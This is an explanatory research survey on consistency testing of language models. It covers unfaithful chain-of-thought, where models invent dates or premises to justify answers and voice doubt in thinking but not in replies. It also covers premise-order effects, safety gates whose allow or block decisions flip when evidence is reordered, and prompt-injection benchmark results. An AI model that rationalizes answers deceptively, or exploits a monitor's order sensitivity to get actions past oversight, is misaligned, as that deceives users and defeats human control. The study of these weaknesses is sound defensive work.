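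In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking compared the release dates of two Indian films, *Taal* (1999) and *Puratchikkaaran*, whose date it probably did not know. It answered "yes" 25 times out of 25 when asked whether *Taal* was released later, and 23 times out of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* was. When the researchers asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model without thinking replied that it did not know. With thinking, it gave five dates ranging from 1987 to 2013, two of them before 1999. If it had drawn a date at random from that range each time, it would have answered "yes" to each question in roughly half the runs. The date it invented therefore depended on the question and nearly always led to "yes". The model expressed doubt about the dates in 32% of its thinking traces but never in its final replies.

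Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for the lean inside Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts something from a network's internal activity, to estimate the share of yes answers for each type of question. On topics left out of its training, the best probe explained about two thirds of the variation, so the lean is partly predictable before the model writes anything. But the result covers only one model, the figure comes from the best of many layers and positions, and the probe predicted the lean of each group of questions, not individual answers. Early activity could also encode the wording that later affects recall. Changing the activity and observing the answers would be a stronger test, but the researchers leave that to future work.

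In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five small models and other yes-or-no tasks. On most combinations of model and task, their probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 before the reasoning began. The probes did worst on logical deduction, where the models most needed to work out the answer in writing. Pushing the models' activity along a probe's direction changed more answers than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. Some models then invented premises to fit the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player".

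This shows that a model can produce false reasons for an answer that something else has determined. However, Cox and colleagues applied the push throughout the written reasoning, so it may have altered the reasoning directly as well as an earlier decision. In a reasoning model, the push changed few answers.

Other evidence suggests that both explanations are sometimes right. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asked for each length separately. In many of the Qwen3 reasoning traces they sampled, the model seemed to choose an answer before giving any numbers. In others, the numbers differed from those the same model gave when asked directly, as the recall explanation would predict.

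Written reasoning can also affect the answer even when it leaves something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found this in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B when the reasoning did not mention a planted hint. An omission therefore shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Similarly, the reversed questions show that the model did not apply a stable set of facts and standards, but they don't show how often it chose an answer before writing its reasoning.

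### Why a low rate does not certify the reasoning

Arcuschin and colleagues call what they measure *behavioral faithfulness* and describe it as necessary but not sufficient for written reasoning to match the internal process. If the recall explanation is correct for some pairs, it isn't necessary either, because a model's written reasoning could match its internal process each time even though its answers contradict each other.

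A model can answer consistently in both directions and still give unfaithful explanations. Suppose it always says that the more famous of two rivers is longer, then writes down lengths that agree. Reversing the question doesn't change which river is more famous, so the model correctly reverses its answer every time. Its rate of unfaithful pairs would be zero, even though its explanations never mention fame. Lehmann and colleagues found a milder form of this tendency in all ten models they tested. After they balanced the other cues, the models were roughly 10% to 25% more likely to be right when the larger item was also the more popular one.

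A model can also do very well on reversed comparisons and badly elsewhere. Arcuschin and colleagues examined correct solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, looking for clearly illogical steps that the model presented as sound. An automated judge flagged at least one such step in 26 of the 114 correct solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, the model with the lowest rate on the comparisons.

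In one example, the version without thinking had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It correctly answered n = 1, but for n = 2 it tried one set of values, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upward.

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label whether the reasoning of four models was faithful on logic, factual, mathematical and biological questions. The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers (23%) and faithful for 189 of 393 wrong answers (48%). The correctness of an answer was therefore a poor guide to whether its reasoning was faithful, although the experts could see only the text and relied on signs such as skipped steps and selective explanations.

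Nor does agreement within pairs guarantee that a larger set of answers fits together. A model may put A before B, B before C and C before A, and reverse each answer correctly when asked the other way round. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for such loops by asking about every ordered pair in a set of events, places or family members. (They use "self-consistent" for answers that fit together, not for agreement between repeated runs.) For N events or places, they put the items in an order that roughly fits the model's answers and count the answers that go against it:

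inconsistency = answers against the order / (N(N − 1)/2)

A model that answered "before" to every question would score 100%, because one answer in each pair must contradict whatever order the items are put in. On three sets of 20 dated items, GPT-4o scored between 1.1% and 13.7%, DeepSeek-R1 between 1.1% and 9.5%, and Llama 3 8B between 24% and 27%. Unlike the criteria of Arcuschin and colleagues, this score does not distinguish a consistent bias toward one answer from guessing, since a model that guessed would also contradict itself on half the pairs. A perfect score of 0% would not show that the answers are true. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers are coherent but useless because it places every country at the North Pole with an area of one square meter.

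### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 4,834 pairs on the leading models of 2026, so the rates above should not be applied to them. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that in related tests, current models, including reasoning models, still have strong biases toward yes or no, and the direction depends on the model.

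The closest large study is *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). Huang asked ten frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. As with reversed comparisons, the two answers should be opposite. Huang measured each model's lean toward "yes" or "no" on a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"), and varied which word the prompt printed first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking scored −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position in the prompt. With thinking, the lean shrank by 0.70. Arcuschin and colleagues always printed "YES / NO" in that order, so their test could not separate these two causes.

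Huang also found that a score near zero can hide a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna scored −0.08 on the yes-or-no questions and would have passed an ordinary reversal test. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model favored the affirmative answer by 0.42. In a yes-or-no question, a bias toward affirming and a bias toward the word "no" can cancel each other out. Huang studied moral choices without a correct answer and did not compare written reasons, so the results are evidence about the model's lean toward an answer, not about rationalization.

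Comparing reasons has also become harder. According to the LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and all the GPT and Gemini models it covers, show users only a summary of their reasoning. A tester can still count contradictory answers from these models, but summarizing may introduce differences between the stated reasons or hide a change of argument that the full text would reveal.

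## Shuffling the premises of a reasoning problem

The order of the premises in a reasoning problem doesn't change what follows from them, but it can make the answer harder to find. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) shuffled the premises of deduction problems that models solved reasonably well, and performance dropped by more than 30% in some cases. The models did best when the premises came in the order in which a solver would use them, and had trouble when they had to jump back and forth between premises. Reordering the sentences of school mathematics problems also reduced accuracy significantly.

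He, He and colleagues have since tried to remove the effect by training models on problems with shuffled premises, in *Order Doesn’t Matter, But Reasoning Does*. Order still affects newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that it significantly affected accuracy on every type of logic problem in its test set. On one type, shuffling helped because it broke up misleading patterns formed by related statements that were next to each other in the original order.

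Chen and colleagues compared shuffled premises with the most convenient order. An order test usually compares two arbitrary orders, which is a milder change, so the 30% drop doesn't indicate how often a model will fail such a test.

### People standing in a line

Jiang and Zhai make the milder comparison with puzzles about people standing in a line of between 4 and 1,024 people. The model reads one fact about each pair of neighbors, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order. It then answers a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends, such as whether Amy is in front of Dan. The right answer is "yes" half the time. A second, equivalent version of each puzzle uses the converse wording for some facts ("Bob is behind Amy") and puts the names and facts in a new random order. The researchers gave six models 200 of these pairs of puzzles at each of nine line lengths.

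They also tested the parts of this change separately on GPT-4.1 and on GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The table shows accuracy on the second version and the share of answers that changed from the first.

| Second version | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 answers changed | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical prompt | 93.4% | 3.6% | 95.0% | 6.3% |
| Facts reshuffled | 93.2% | 7.4% | 93.6% | 8.9% |
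| Half the facts reworded | 90.3% | 10.1% | 84.8% | 14.5% |
| All facts reworded | 84.1% | 19.8% | 82.4% | 18.6% |
| All reworded and reshuffled | 84.1% | 20.3% | 82.9% | 18.8% |

Reshuffling alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording every fact without changing its meaning or position, such as replacing "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy", lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. A developer who had only shuffled the facts would have missed this drop and concluded that both models handled equivalent puzzles almost equally well.

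The puzzles may be unusually easy to solve in any order. The person at the front of the line appears in only one fact, which places them in front of someone else. Jiang and Zhai point out that a model can answer from that fact alone, without reconstructing the line. The shortcut works wherever the fact appears, which may explain why reshuffling hurt performance so little here and so much in problems that require several steps. The converse wording makes the shortcut harder to use because the person at the front is now named second.

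Changing the vocabulary had an even larger effect on GPT-4.1. When the same puzzles used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", its accuracy on the first version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" 78% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, however, improved from 81.4% to 86.2%, so the effect of rewording on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

### Agreement on wrong answers

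The full comparison combines rewording with reshuffling. In lines of four people, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.3% accuracy and was right in both versions on 97.0% of the puzzles. With 1,024 people, it averaged 73.1% but was right in both versions on only 56.8%. It changed its answer on 32.7% of the puzzles and was wrong both times on 10.5%. Flagging every disagreement would catch about 61% of the errors.

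A weaker model can give consistent answers more often than a stronger one. On puzzles about lines of eight people, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. But Qwen was right only about 57% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini about 82%. These figures imply that Qwen gave the same wrong answer to both versions of about 31% of the puzzles, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on fewer than 5%.

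Jiang and Zhai expose this kind of agreement with a correction for chance. If a model answers "yes" with probability q regardless of the puzzle, its two answers agree with probability

e = q² + (1 − q)²

The corrected score measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this level:

κ = (agreement − e) / (1 − e)

A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time will agree with itself on 82% of the puzzles even if it ignores their content. Its κ is then 0, while perfect agreement gives 1. Qwen3.5-9B's κ, averaged over the nine lengths, was 0.00. κ can also separate models with similar raw agreement. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with themselves on 67.3% and 67.0% of the puzzles, but their κ values were 0.30 and 0.16, because GPT-5 favored one of the two answers more strongly.

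The correction needs no answer key, since q is the share of "yes" answers, but like the flip rate it can miss stable errors. A model that always misread the direction of the question would still have a κ of 1. The correction is also undefined for a model that always answers "yes", because e is then 1.

Some of the disagreement is due to chance. GPT-5-mini changed its answer on 32.9% of the puzzles between versions, but also on 24.9% when given the identical prompt twice. Across the six models, agreement between versions was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than agreement between identical prompts. This difference is a rough estimate of the effect of the changes, because the researchers repeated only the first version, and a model's answers may vary more on the second.

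### More reasoning and longer lines

Letting a model reason before it answers improves its results considerably. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions of 79.2% of the puzzles with up to 1,024 people. Agreement rose to 96.0% with low reasoning effort and 99.4% with high effort. Accuracy with high effort was above 99% on both versions. On the longest of these lines, agreement with low effort was only 78.0%.

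With 2,048 people, even at high effort, the model was right on 94.0% of the original versions but only 65.0% of the equivalent ones, and the two answers agreed on 67.0% of the puzzles. None of its answers was cut off, so it had not run out of room. Jiang and Zhai caution that the reworded facts were scattered throughout the line at this length, whereas in the shorter lines they all came from one end. The failure may therefore come from the scattered rewording, the length or both. The model's accuracy on the original versions, which had no reworded facts, suggests that length alone lowered its accuracy by only a few points.

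Results on the same puzzles show why raw agreement is a poor way to choose between settings. With low effort, GPT-5.4's answers to the original and equivalent versions agreed on 82.5% of the puzzles, far more than with high effort. But only 64.5% of its answers to the original versions and 53.0% of its answers to the equivalent ones were correct, and its κ was 0.05, compared with 0.21 for high effort.

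Long reasoning can also hit the token limit before the model finishes its answer. When Qwen3.5-27B was allowed to think and finished both answers within its limit of 24,000 tokens, they agreed 99.9% of the time. Counting unfinished answers as disagreements lowers the figure to 75.4%. Reporting only completed pairs can therefore make a model look far more dependable than it would be in use.

### What a stable answer says about the reasoning

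A model can give correct answers for every order of the facts without using the facts as intended. An early version of Jiang and Zhai's generator began each puzzle by listing the people in the same order as in the line. After training on these puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B answered almost every new one correctly, with 99.9% agreement between versions. When the researchers shuffled the list of names, its accuracy fell to 62% on one version and 66% on the other. The model had learned to use the order of the names, which revealed the answer. Shuffling only the facts could not have exposed this, because the list would have stayed the same.

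A model that answers reordered problems correctly may not represent them internally as the same problem. Tao (2026) tested this in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, using 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The problems consisted of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant rules of the same kind. To find G(F(3)), the model has to apply F to 3 and then G to the result. Tao presented each of 100 problems in the same 50 orders and recorded the models' internal activity before they answered.

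For each order, Tao averaged this activity over all 100 problems, then calculated

separation = variation between the averages for different orders / variation among problems in the same order

A high separation value means that the activity clearly reflects the order of the rules. The more accurate models had higher values, the opposite of what we would expect if good reasoners discarded the order. The rank correlation between accuracy and separation was 0.86 for two-step problems with four irrelevant chains of rules, 0.73 with seven irrelevant chains, and 0.62 for three-step problems. After Tao adjusted for model size, the correlations fell to 0.82, 0.65 and 0.47, and the last was no longer statistically significant.

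These results show that a model can answer accurately even when its internal activity depends strongly on the order of the rules. The model may need to track each rule's position to find it, which is harmless if the position doesn't influence the answer. Sensitivity to order inside a model is therefore not a fault in itself, and a stable answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model processed each version in the same way.

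The study does not show that representing order improves reasoning. Tao didn't alter the models' internal activity to see whether their answers changed, and many of the models are related. The measure may reflect superficial traces of position instead of the logical structure. It also rises if a model represents different problems more similarly, because the representations of problems in the same order then vary less. The "order-invariant answers" in the title are the correct answers. Tao reports accuracy averaged over the orders, not how often a model changed its answer, so even the more accurate models may have changed their answers on many problems.

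Jiang and Zhai found a different mismatch between internal activity and answers. On lines of up to 32 people, Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to more than 90% of the questions about who was in front. Yet a linear probe could recover the right answer from the model's internal activity with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on both versions. A strong tendency to say "yes" may have overridden information the model already had. A repeated wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to work out the right one.

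### Reordering compared with other changes

Reordering the premises is one of many changes that leave the logic of a problem intact. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 20 such changes. They started with problems from three collections that state each premise in both English and first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects and their properties. They changed the formal version according to a law of logic and had a language model translate the result back into English. Six models then judged whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown, given the premises. If the translation is accurate, a changed verdict proves that the model made an error.

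The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed for eight of these changes.

| Change to the problem | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Premises reordered | 14.8% |
| Irrelevant premise added | 14.8% |
| One premise repeated | 15.9% |
| "If A, then B" rewritten as "not A, or B" | 26.5% |
| Names of objects replaced | 32.1% |
| Conclusion negated twice | 33.4% |
| Names of properties replaced | 34.0% |
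| "Or" and a false statement added to the conclusion | 37.5% |

Changes to the set of premises had the smallest effect, averaging 16.3%, compared with 24.8% for changes to the form of a statement, 33.1% for renaming and 33.8% for changes to the conclusion. All six models were least sensitive to changes to the premises. For reordering alone, the rate ranged from 8.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 21.0% for DeepSeek Reasoner. As in the puzzles about lines of people, a model that does well under reordering may do much worse when the wording changes.

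Some changes also made the text harder to read, so the comparison doesn't test logic alone. In one example, plain sentences about machine learning became statements such as "if x has property Pre1, then either x has property Pre4...", which might confuse a person too. The three smallest changes had nearly the same effect, which might mean that about 15% of the verdicts were so unstable that almost any change to the problem could alter them. Zhou and colleagues turned off randomness where they could, but they did not measure how often verdicts changed when they ran the identical problem again.

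Faulty translations seem to explain few of the changed verdicts. GPT-5.4 screened 360 of them and flagged 54 as possible mistakes. People checked those 54 and found four translations that had altered the meaning, plus one verdict the software had misread. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 1.4%, although any bad translations GPT-5.4 missed would raise it.

Zhou and colleagues also counted the errors that their test missed. Across all the changes, GPT-5.2 was right on both versions of 56.8% of the problems, changed its verdict on 26.8% and gave the same wrong verdict twice on 16.4%. It was wrong on 26.7% of the original problems, so it repeated about 62% of those errors after the change. Across the six models, this share ranged from 50% to 71%. Comparing two versions therefore exposed at most half of each model's errors on the original problems, even though the test used a much wider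 range of changes than an order test does.

The rate of changed verdicts can rise even when a model improves. When Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek Reasoner to reason step by step, its rate of changed verdicts rose from 20.7% to 29.4%. But the share of problems it got right in both versions also rose, from 49.9% to 56.7%, and the share on which it gave the same wrong verdict in both fell from 29.4% to 13.9%. The model now solved, in at least one version, many of the problems it had consistently gotten wrong. A tester without an answer key would have seen only the increase in changed verdicts and might have rejected the better prompt.

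### When one order is better

Order affects human reasoning too. In one card game problem, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. In one experiment, 60% of people agreed that Mary must have an ace. That doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is true.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a psychological theory that explains such mistakes. According to the theory, people keep several possibilities in mind and drop those that seem to fit new information less well. Sally's king matches the first possibility, so people discard the second too early. If they hear about Sally first, they have no possibilities to discard yet, so the order of the premises can determine whether they make the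 mistake.

The researchers generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, gave them to 38 language models, and then reversed the order of the premises. Depending on the model, between 20% and 88% of the predicted fallacies turned into correct answers. The share was 68% for GPT-4.5 and 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reduction in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 of the models.

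These percentages probably overstate the advantage of the reversed order. The researchers chose problems they expected to cause a fallacy in the original order, which put that order at a disadvantage. The percentages also count only wrong answers that became right. Some would have become right if the models had seen the same problem again, and reversing the premises may have caused new mistakes. Still, the results suggest that reordering can change answers in a predictable direction. According to *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, people and models may share some preferences about order, although models are much more susceptible to its effects.

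If one order reliably produces better answers, a developer can use it. For a proof, that might be the order in which the steps use the premises. But finding the best order may require solving the problem first, and the best order can differ between models. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on inferences from rules with exceptions, such as concluding from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety probably flies. Without worked examples, most models did better when the fact about Tweety came first. With worked examples, they often did better when the general rule came first.

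The best order also depended on the type of inference. In another task, the models were told that adults have driving licenses and that Mary doesn't have one, and had to decide whether it is reasonable to infer that she isn't an adult. GPT-4o did better with the fact about Mary first, whereas GPT-4 Turbo did worse, and one version of it fell below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who wants to use a fixed order of premises would therefore have to test it with the same model, prompt and type of problem they plan to use.

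## Reordering what a safety monitor reads

Some language models supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, for example to change a booking or issue a refund. A *gate* is a supervising model that reads each proposed tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. It usually reads other evidence along with the call, such as the company's policy and the conversation with the user. The order in which these appear shouldn't affect its decision.

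In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) had seven LLM judges act as gates for 98 tool calls from a benchmark for conversational agents. Each judge read the evidence as a set of labeled fields, in one standard order and in ten random ones (eight for K2-Horizon-375B and six for Gemini 3.8 Flash). The text was identical every time. The method does not shuffle the turns within a conversation, because the researchers treat their order as part of the content.

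| Judge | Calls with different decisions across orders | Of these, only between "allow" and "block" | Calls with different decisions on same-order repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 (7%) | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 (17%) | 17 | 0 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 25 (26%) | 25 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64 (65%) | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87 (89%) | 70 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 (90%) | 11 | 0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89 (91%) | 10 | 0 |

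Random variation explains few of these flips, since no judge changed more than four decisions when given the same order again. Gemini had fewer chances to flip because it read fewer orders, but it was also the most stable on the seven orders that all the judges read. Across those orders, the other six judges flipped on 13% to 85% of the calls.

The three most stable judges flipped only between allowing an action and blocking it. Gemma, Llama and Mistral mostly flipped between allowing an action and escalating it, which at least brings in a person under one of the orders. The stable judges may differ simply because they escalated very rarely.

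Their flip rates were also low partly because they seldom intervened. In the standard order, Qwen3.8-27B allowed all but 5 of the 98 calls, yet reordering changed its decision on 17. Gemini allowed all but 6 and flipped on 7. A tester should therefore compare the number of flips with the number of actions the gate stops.

Reordering the policy can also change a judge's verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, moved a policy's exceptions out of the individual rules and into a section at the front. Three annotators checked that the meaning stayed the same. Judges used both versions to label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. The move changed 9.1% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, after subtracting the rate at which verdicts changed when the same input was repeated. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest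 judge tested, showed no change beyond its repeat rate, which was 6.3%.

As a control, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe", so the verdicts did depend on what the policy said. By the paper's own figures, this meaningful change had an effect several times larger than the meaningless changes did, although the paper describes the effects as comparable.

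### Acting only when several orders agree

Bounite and Iklassov have the gate's operator draw several random orders and show the judge the evidence in each, to remove the gate's dependence on the order of a request. The gate acts only if the answers agree. Otherwise it abstains, and the action goes to a person or does not run. The operator's orders replace the request's original order, so a deterministic judge reaches the same decision however the request was arranged.

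The researchers tried this live with Llama-3.1-8B, submitting each of the 98 calls in two arrangements. When they asked the judge directly, its decision differed between the two arrangements on 41 calls. When the operator drew three orders, the two arrangements always led to the same result, but the gate abstained about half the time.

For all seven judges, they also used the recorded answers to simulate two operators drawing their orders independently. They counted a contradiction when both operators' gates reached a decision and the decisions differed.

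| Judge | Contradictions, one order | Contradictions, majority of three | Contradictions, all three agree | Abstentions, all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 4% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 17% | 1% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 28% | 1% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 28% | 1% | 57% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 28% | 2% | 57% |

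Requiring three matching answers reduced contradictions from 3–47% of calls to 0–2%. This gate takes three judge calls per decision instead of one, and a person has to review the proposals on which it abstains. It abstains on 5% to about 10% of proposals with the three most stable judges, and on 38% to 65% with the other four. A majority vote avoids most abstentions, but with the weaker judges it still produces contradictions on 17% to 28% of calls.

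Sorting the evidence into one fixed order takes less compute, because the judge reads it only once, and makes the decision independent of the order in which the evidence arrived. However, the fixed order may produce an unusual decision. Depending on the judge, the decision in the fixed order differed from the one most random orders produced for between 2% and 48% of the calls. A gate that uses only the fixed order doesn't reveal this, whereas a gate that compares several orders abstains more often when the judge is sensitive to order.

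### Why agreement is not accuracy

The 98 calls were not labeled with the correct decisions, so Bounite and Iklassov could measure only whether the gates were consistent. Requiring agreement can make a gate more consistent while leaving most of its decisions wrong.

Suppose a judge should block an action but allows it in 90% of the possible orders. With one random order per evaluation, two evaluations contradict each other 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the gate needs three matching answers, it allows the action with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, blocks it with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, and abstains 27% of the time. Two such evaluations contradict each other only about 0.15% of the time, but when the gate reaches a decision on this action, it is wrong more than 99% of the time.

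The same arithmetic helps when the judge is usually right. If it correctly blocks the action in 90% of the orders, requiring agreement reduces the chance of wrongly allowing it from 10% to 0.1%. Requiring agreement makes the judge's more common decision even more likely to be the final one, so the effect on accuracy depends on how often that decision is right.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a related system on material with known answers, although the system compared pairs of answers rather than approving actions. JEV decided the pairs on which it was confident and passed the rest to GPT-6. When JEV passed 12% of the pairs to GPT-6, the combined system scored 7.5 percentage points below GPT-6 alone if JEV read each pair in one order, and 7.75 points below if it read both orders. Reading the second order therefore added little to a system that already used JEV's confidence. It might add more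 for a judge that gives no usable confidence score.

Making a monitor more consistent has sometimes reduced its accuracy. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) trained guard models, which classify responses as safe or unsafe, to give all rewordings of a response the same score. When the target was the average score of the rewordings, the labels changed less often, but accuracy on a separate safety test fell by about 0.7 points for the larger models and 1.3 for the smaller ones. The training had pushed scores toward "safe", which left fewer rewordings near the boundary between the two labels. A more cautious target made the labels more stable and also raised accuracy.

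### Stable totals, unstable verdicts

Order also affects the benchmarks developers use to measure how safe an agent is. Agent Security Bench (ASB) tests whether instructions planted in a tool's description can divert an agent from the user's task. Bounite and Iklassov used 400 of its cases. ASB scores each case by whether the attack succeeded, and its overall score is the *attack success rate*, the share of cases in which it did.

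The benchmark runs in Python and stores each agent's tools in a collection with no fixed order. The order depends on a number called the hash seed, which Python normally picks at random whenever a program starts. The seed is unrelated to the agent or the attack, but it determines the order in which the agent receives its tools.

With randomness in the models switched off, seven agents gave identical verdicts when the researchers repeated a run with the same seed on the same server. Using a different seed changed an average of 14.2% of verdicts (and up to 17%) for Llama-3.1-8B, the most sensitive agent. The average for the other six agents was between 2.3% and 9.5%. But no agent's attack success rate varied by more than 5 percentage points across the seeds tested.

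The researchers traced the effect to the order of the tools. They compared verdicts on the same case under two seeds 20,770 times, and the verdict changed in 1,313 of these comparisons. It never changed in the 5,439 comparisons where both seeds produced the same tool order. On InjecAgent, a similar benchmark that lists its tools in a fixed order, a new seed changed none of 397 verdicts.

As with JEV's accuracy across rotations, changes in opposite directions cancel. If a is the number of attacks that succeed only with the first seed, b the number that succeed only with the second, and n the number of cases, then

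share of verdicts changed = (a + b)/n
change in attack success rate = (a − b)/n

Gemma-3-27B had the same attack success rate with two different seeds, 8.2% (33 of 400 cases), but 7% of its verdicts (28 cases) differed between the runs. Since the totals matched, 14 attacks must have succeeded only with the first seed and 14 only with the second. More than 40% of the successes in one run were therefore failures in the other. A developer who used either run to decide which weaknesses to fix would have worked from a partly arbitrary list.

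Verdict changes caused by reordering don't always cancel out in the total. When the researchers replaced the seed-dependent tool order with a fixed one, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 29.5% in one order and 48.2% in its reverse. Of the 93 verdicts that differed, 84 changed in the same direction. The gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B also changed, from 0.4 points in one order to 12.6 in the other. Fixing the order made the results repeatable but did not make either total representative.

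Bounite and Iklassov instead gave each case its own random tool order, generated from a recorded key. Changing the hash seed then no longer changed any verdict for any of the seven agents. Changing the key still did, because the agent has to see its tools in some order. For Llama-3.1-8B, a new key changed 13.6% of verdicts on average. But an evaluator can draw several keys and average the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an attack success rate of 38.1%, which is between the rates for the two fixed orders.

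The effect of the seed is harder to measure on commercial services, where identical runs can differ. Repeating a run unchanged altered 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, and the researchers could not separate the seed's effect from this variation. On other services, repeated runs vary very little, which may make the results seem more reliable than they are. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that harmless changes to the prompt moved the results of three tool-calling models 11 to 58 times as much as identical reruns did.

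### Is a reported effect larger than the effect of the seed?

A developer who adds a defense to an agent wants to know whether it caused any drop in successful attacks. ASB's sandwich defense repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate by 4.5 percentage points with one seed and by 1.8 with another.

Bounite and Iklassov's test compares such an effect with the number of verdicts that the seed alone can change. The evaluator runs the agent with and without the defense, each time with two seeds, and calculates

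margin = share of verdicts changed by the seed without the defense + share changed with it

The test attributes the effect to the defense only if the effect exceeds this margin with both seeds. Changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 verdicts without the sandwich defense and 44 with it. The margin is (59 + 44)/400, or 25.8 percentage points, which is far larger than either measured drop.

Each changed verdict moves the attack success rate by 1/400, and the margin covers the worst case, in which every change moves the comparison against the defense. An effect larger than the margin therefore keeps its direction under any other seed that changes no more verdicts than the measured change did. The guarantee does not cover seeds that change more verdicts, or sources of variation the evaluator left out.

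Such a strict test also rejects real effects. Bounite and Iklassov compared the agent with and without the sandwich defense under eight new keys, using the same tool orders for both versions. The defense lowered the attack success rate under every key, by 4.8 points on average. They had fixed this analysis in advance, and the result was statistically significant (p = 0.016). "Not attributable" therefore means that two runs of each version are too few to tell whether the defense has an effect.

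Of 18 combinations of agent and defense, five passed the stricter test. In one of the five, the attack success rate rose by 18.0 and 20.5 points, against a margin of 8.0. The largest decrease came from a defense that adds a warning to the task. It lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's attack success rate by 26.2 and 25.1 points, against a margin of 6.2.

Even that decrease does not show that the agent had become better at recognizing attacks. Of the 110 attacks that the defense stopped with the first seed, 76 ended without the agent calling any tool. The benchmark counts an agent that does nothing as having resisted the attack. It also wrongly counts failed runs as resistance. In four runs, a software incompatibility caused the server to reject all 400 requests, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. Bounite and Iklassov recommend adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", for failed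 runs and separately counting how often the agent acts.

### Using rewordings to limit false alarms

Many safety monitors read a single prompt, which has no separate pieces to shuffle, but testers can reword it instead. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, which Punjabi presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested five classifiers that screen for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. At their default thresholds, Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 flagged between 5% and 92% of the rewordings of 150 harmless prompts.

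Punjabi's remedy sets a separate threshold for each prompt, based on how the classifier scores rewordings. It guarantees that the chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt stays within a chosen limit, for any classifier and even with few rewordings. The guarantee assumes that harmless rewordings are exchangeable, in the same sense as the passages in a fact-check.

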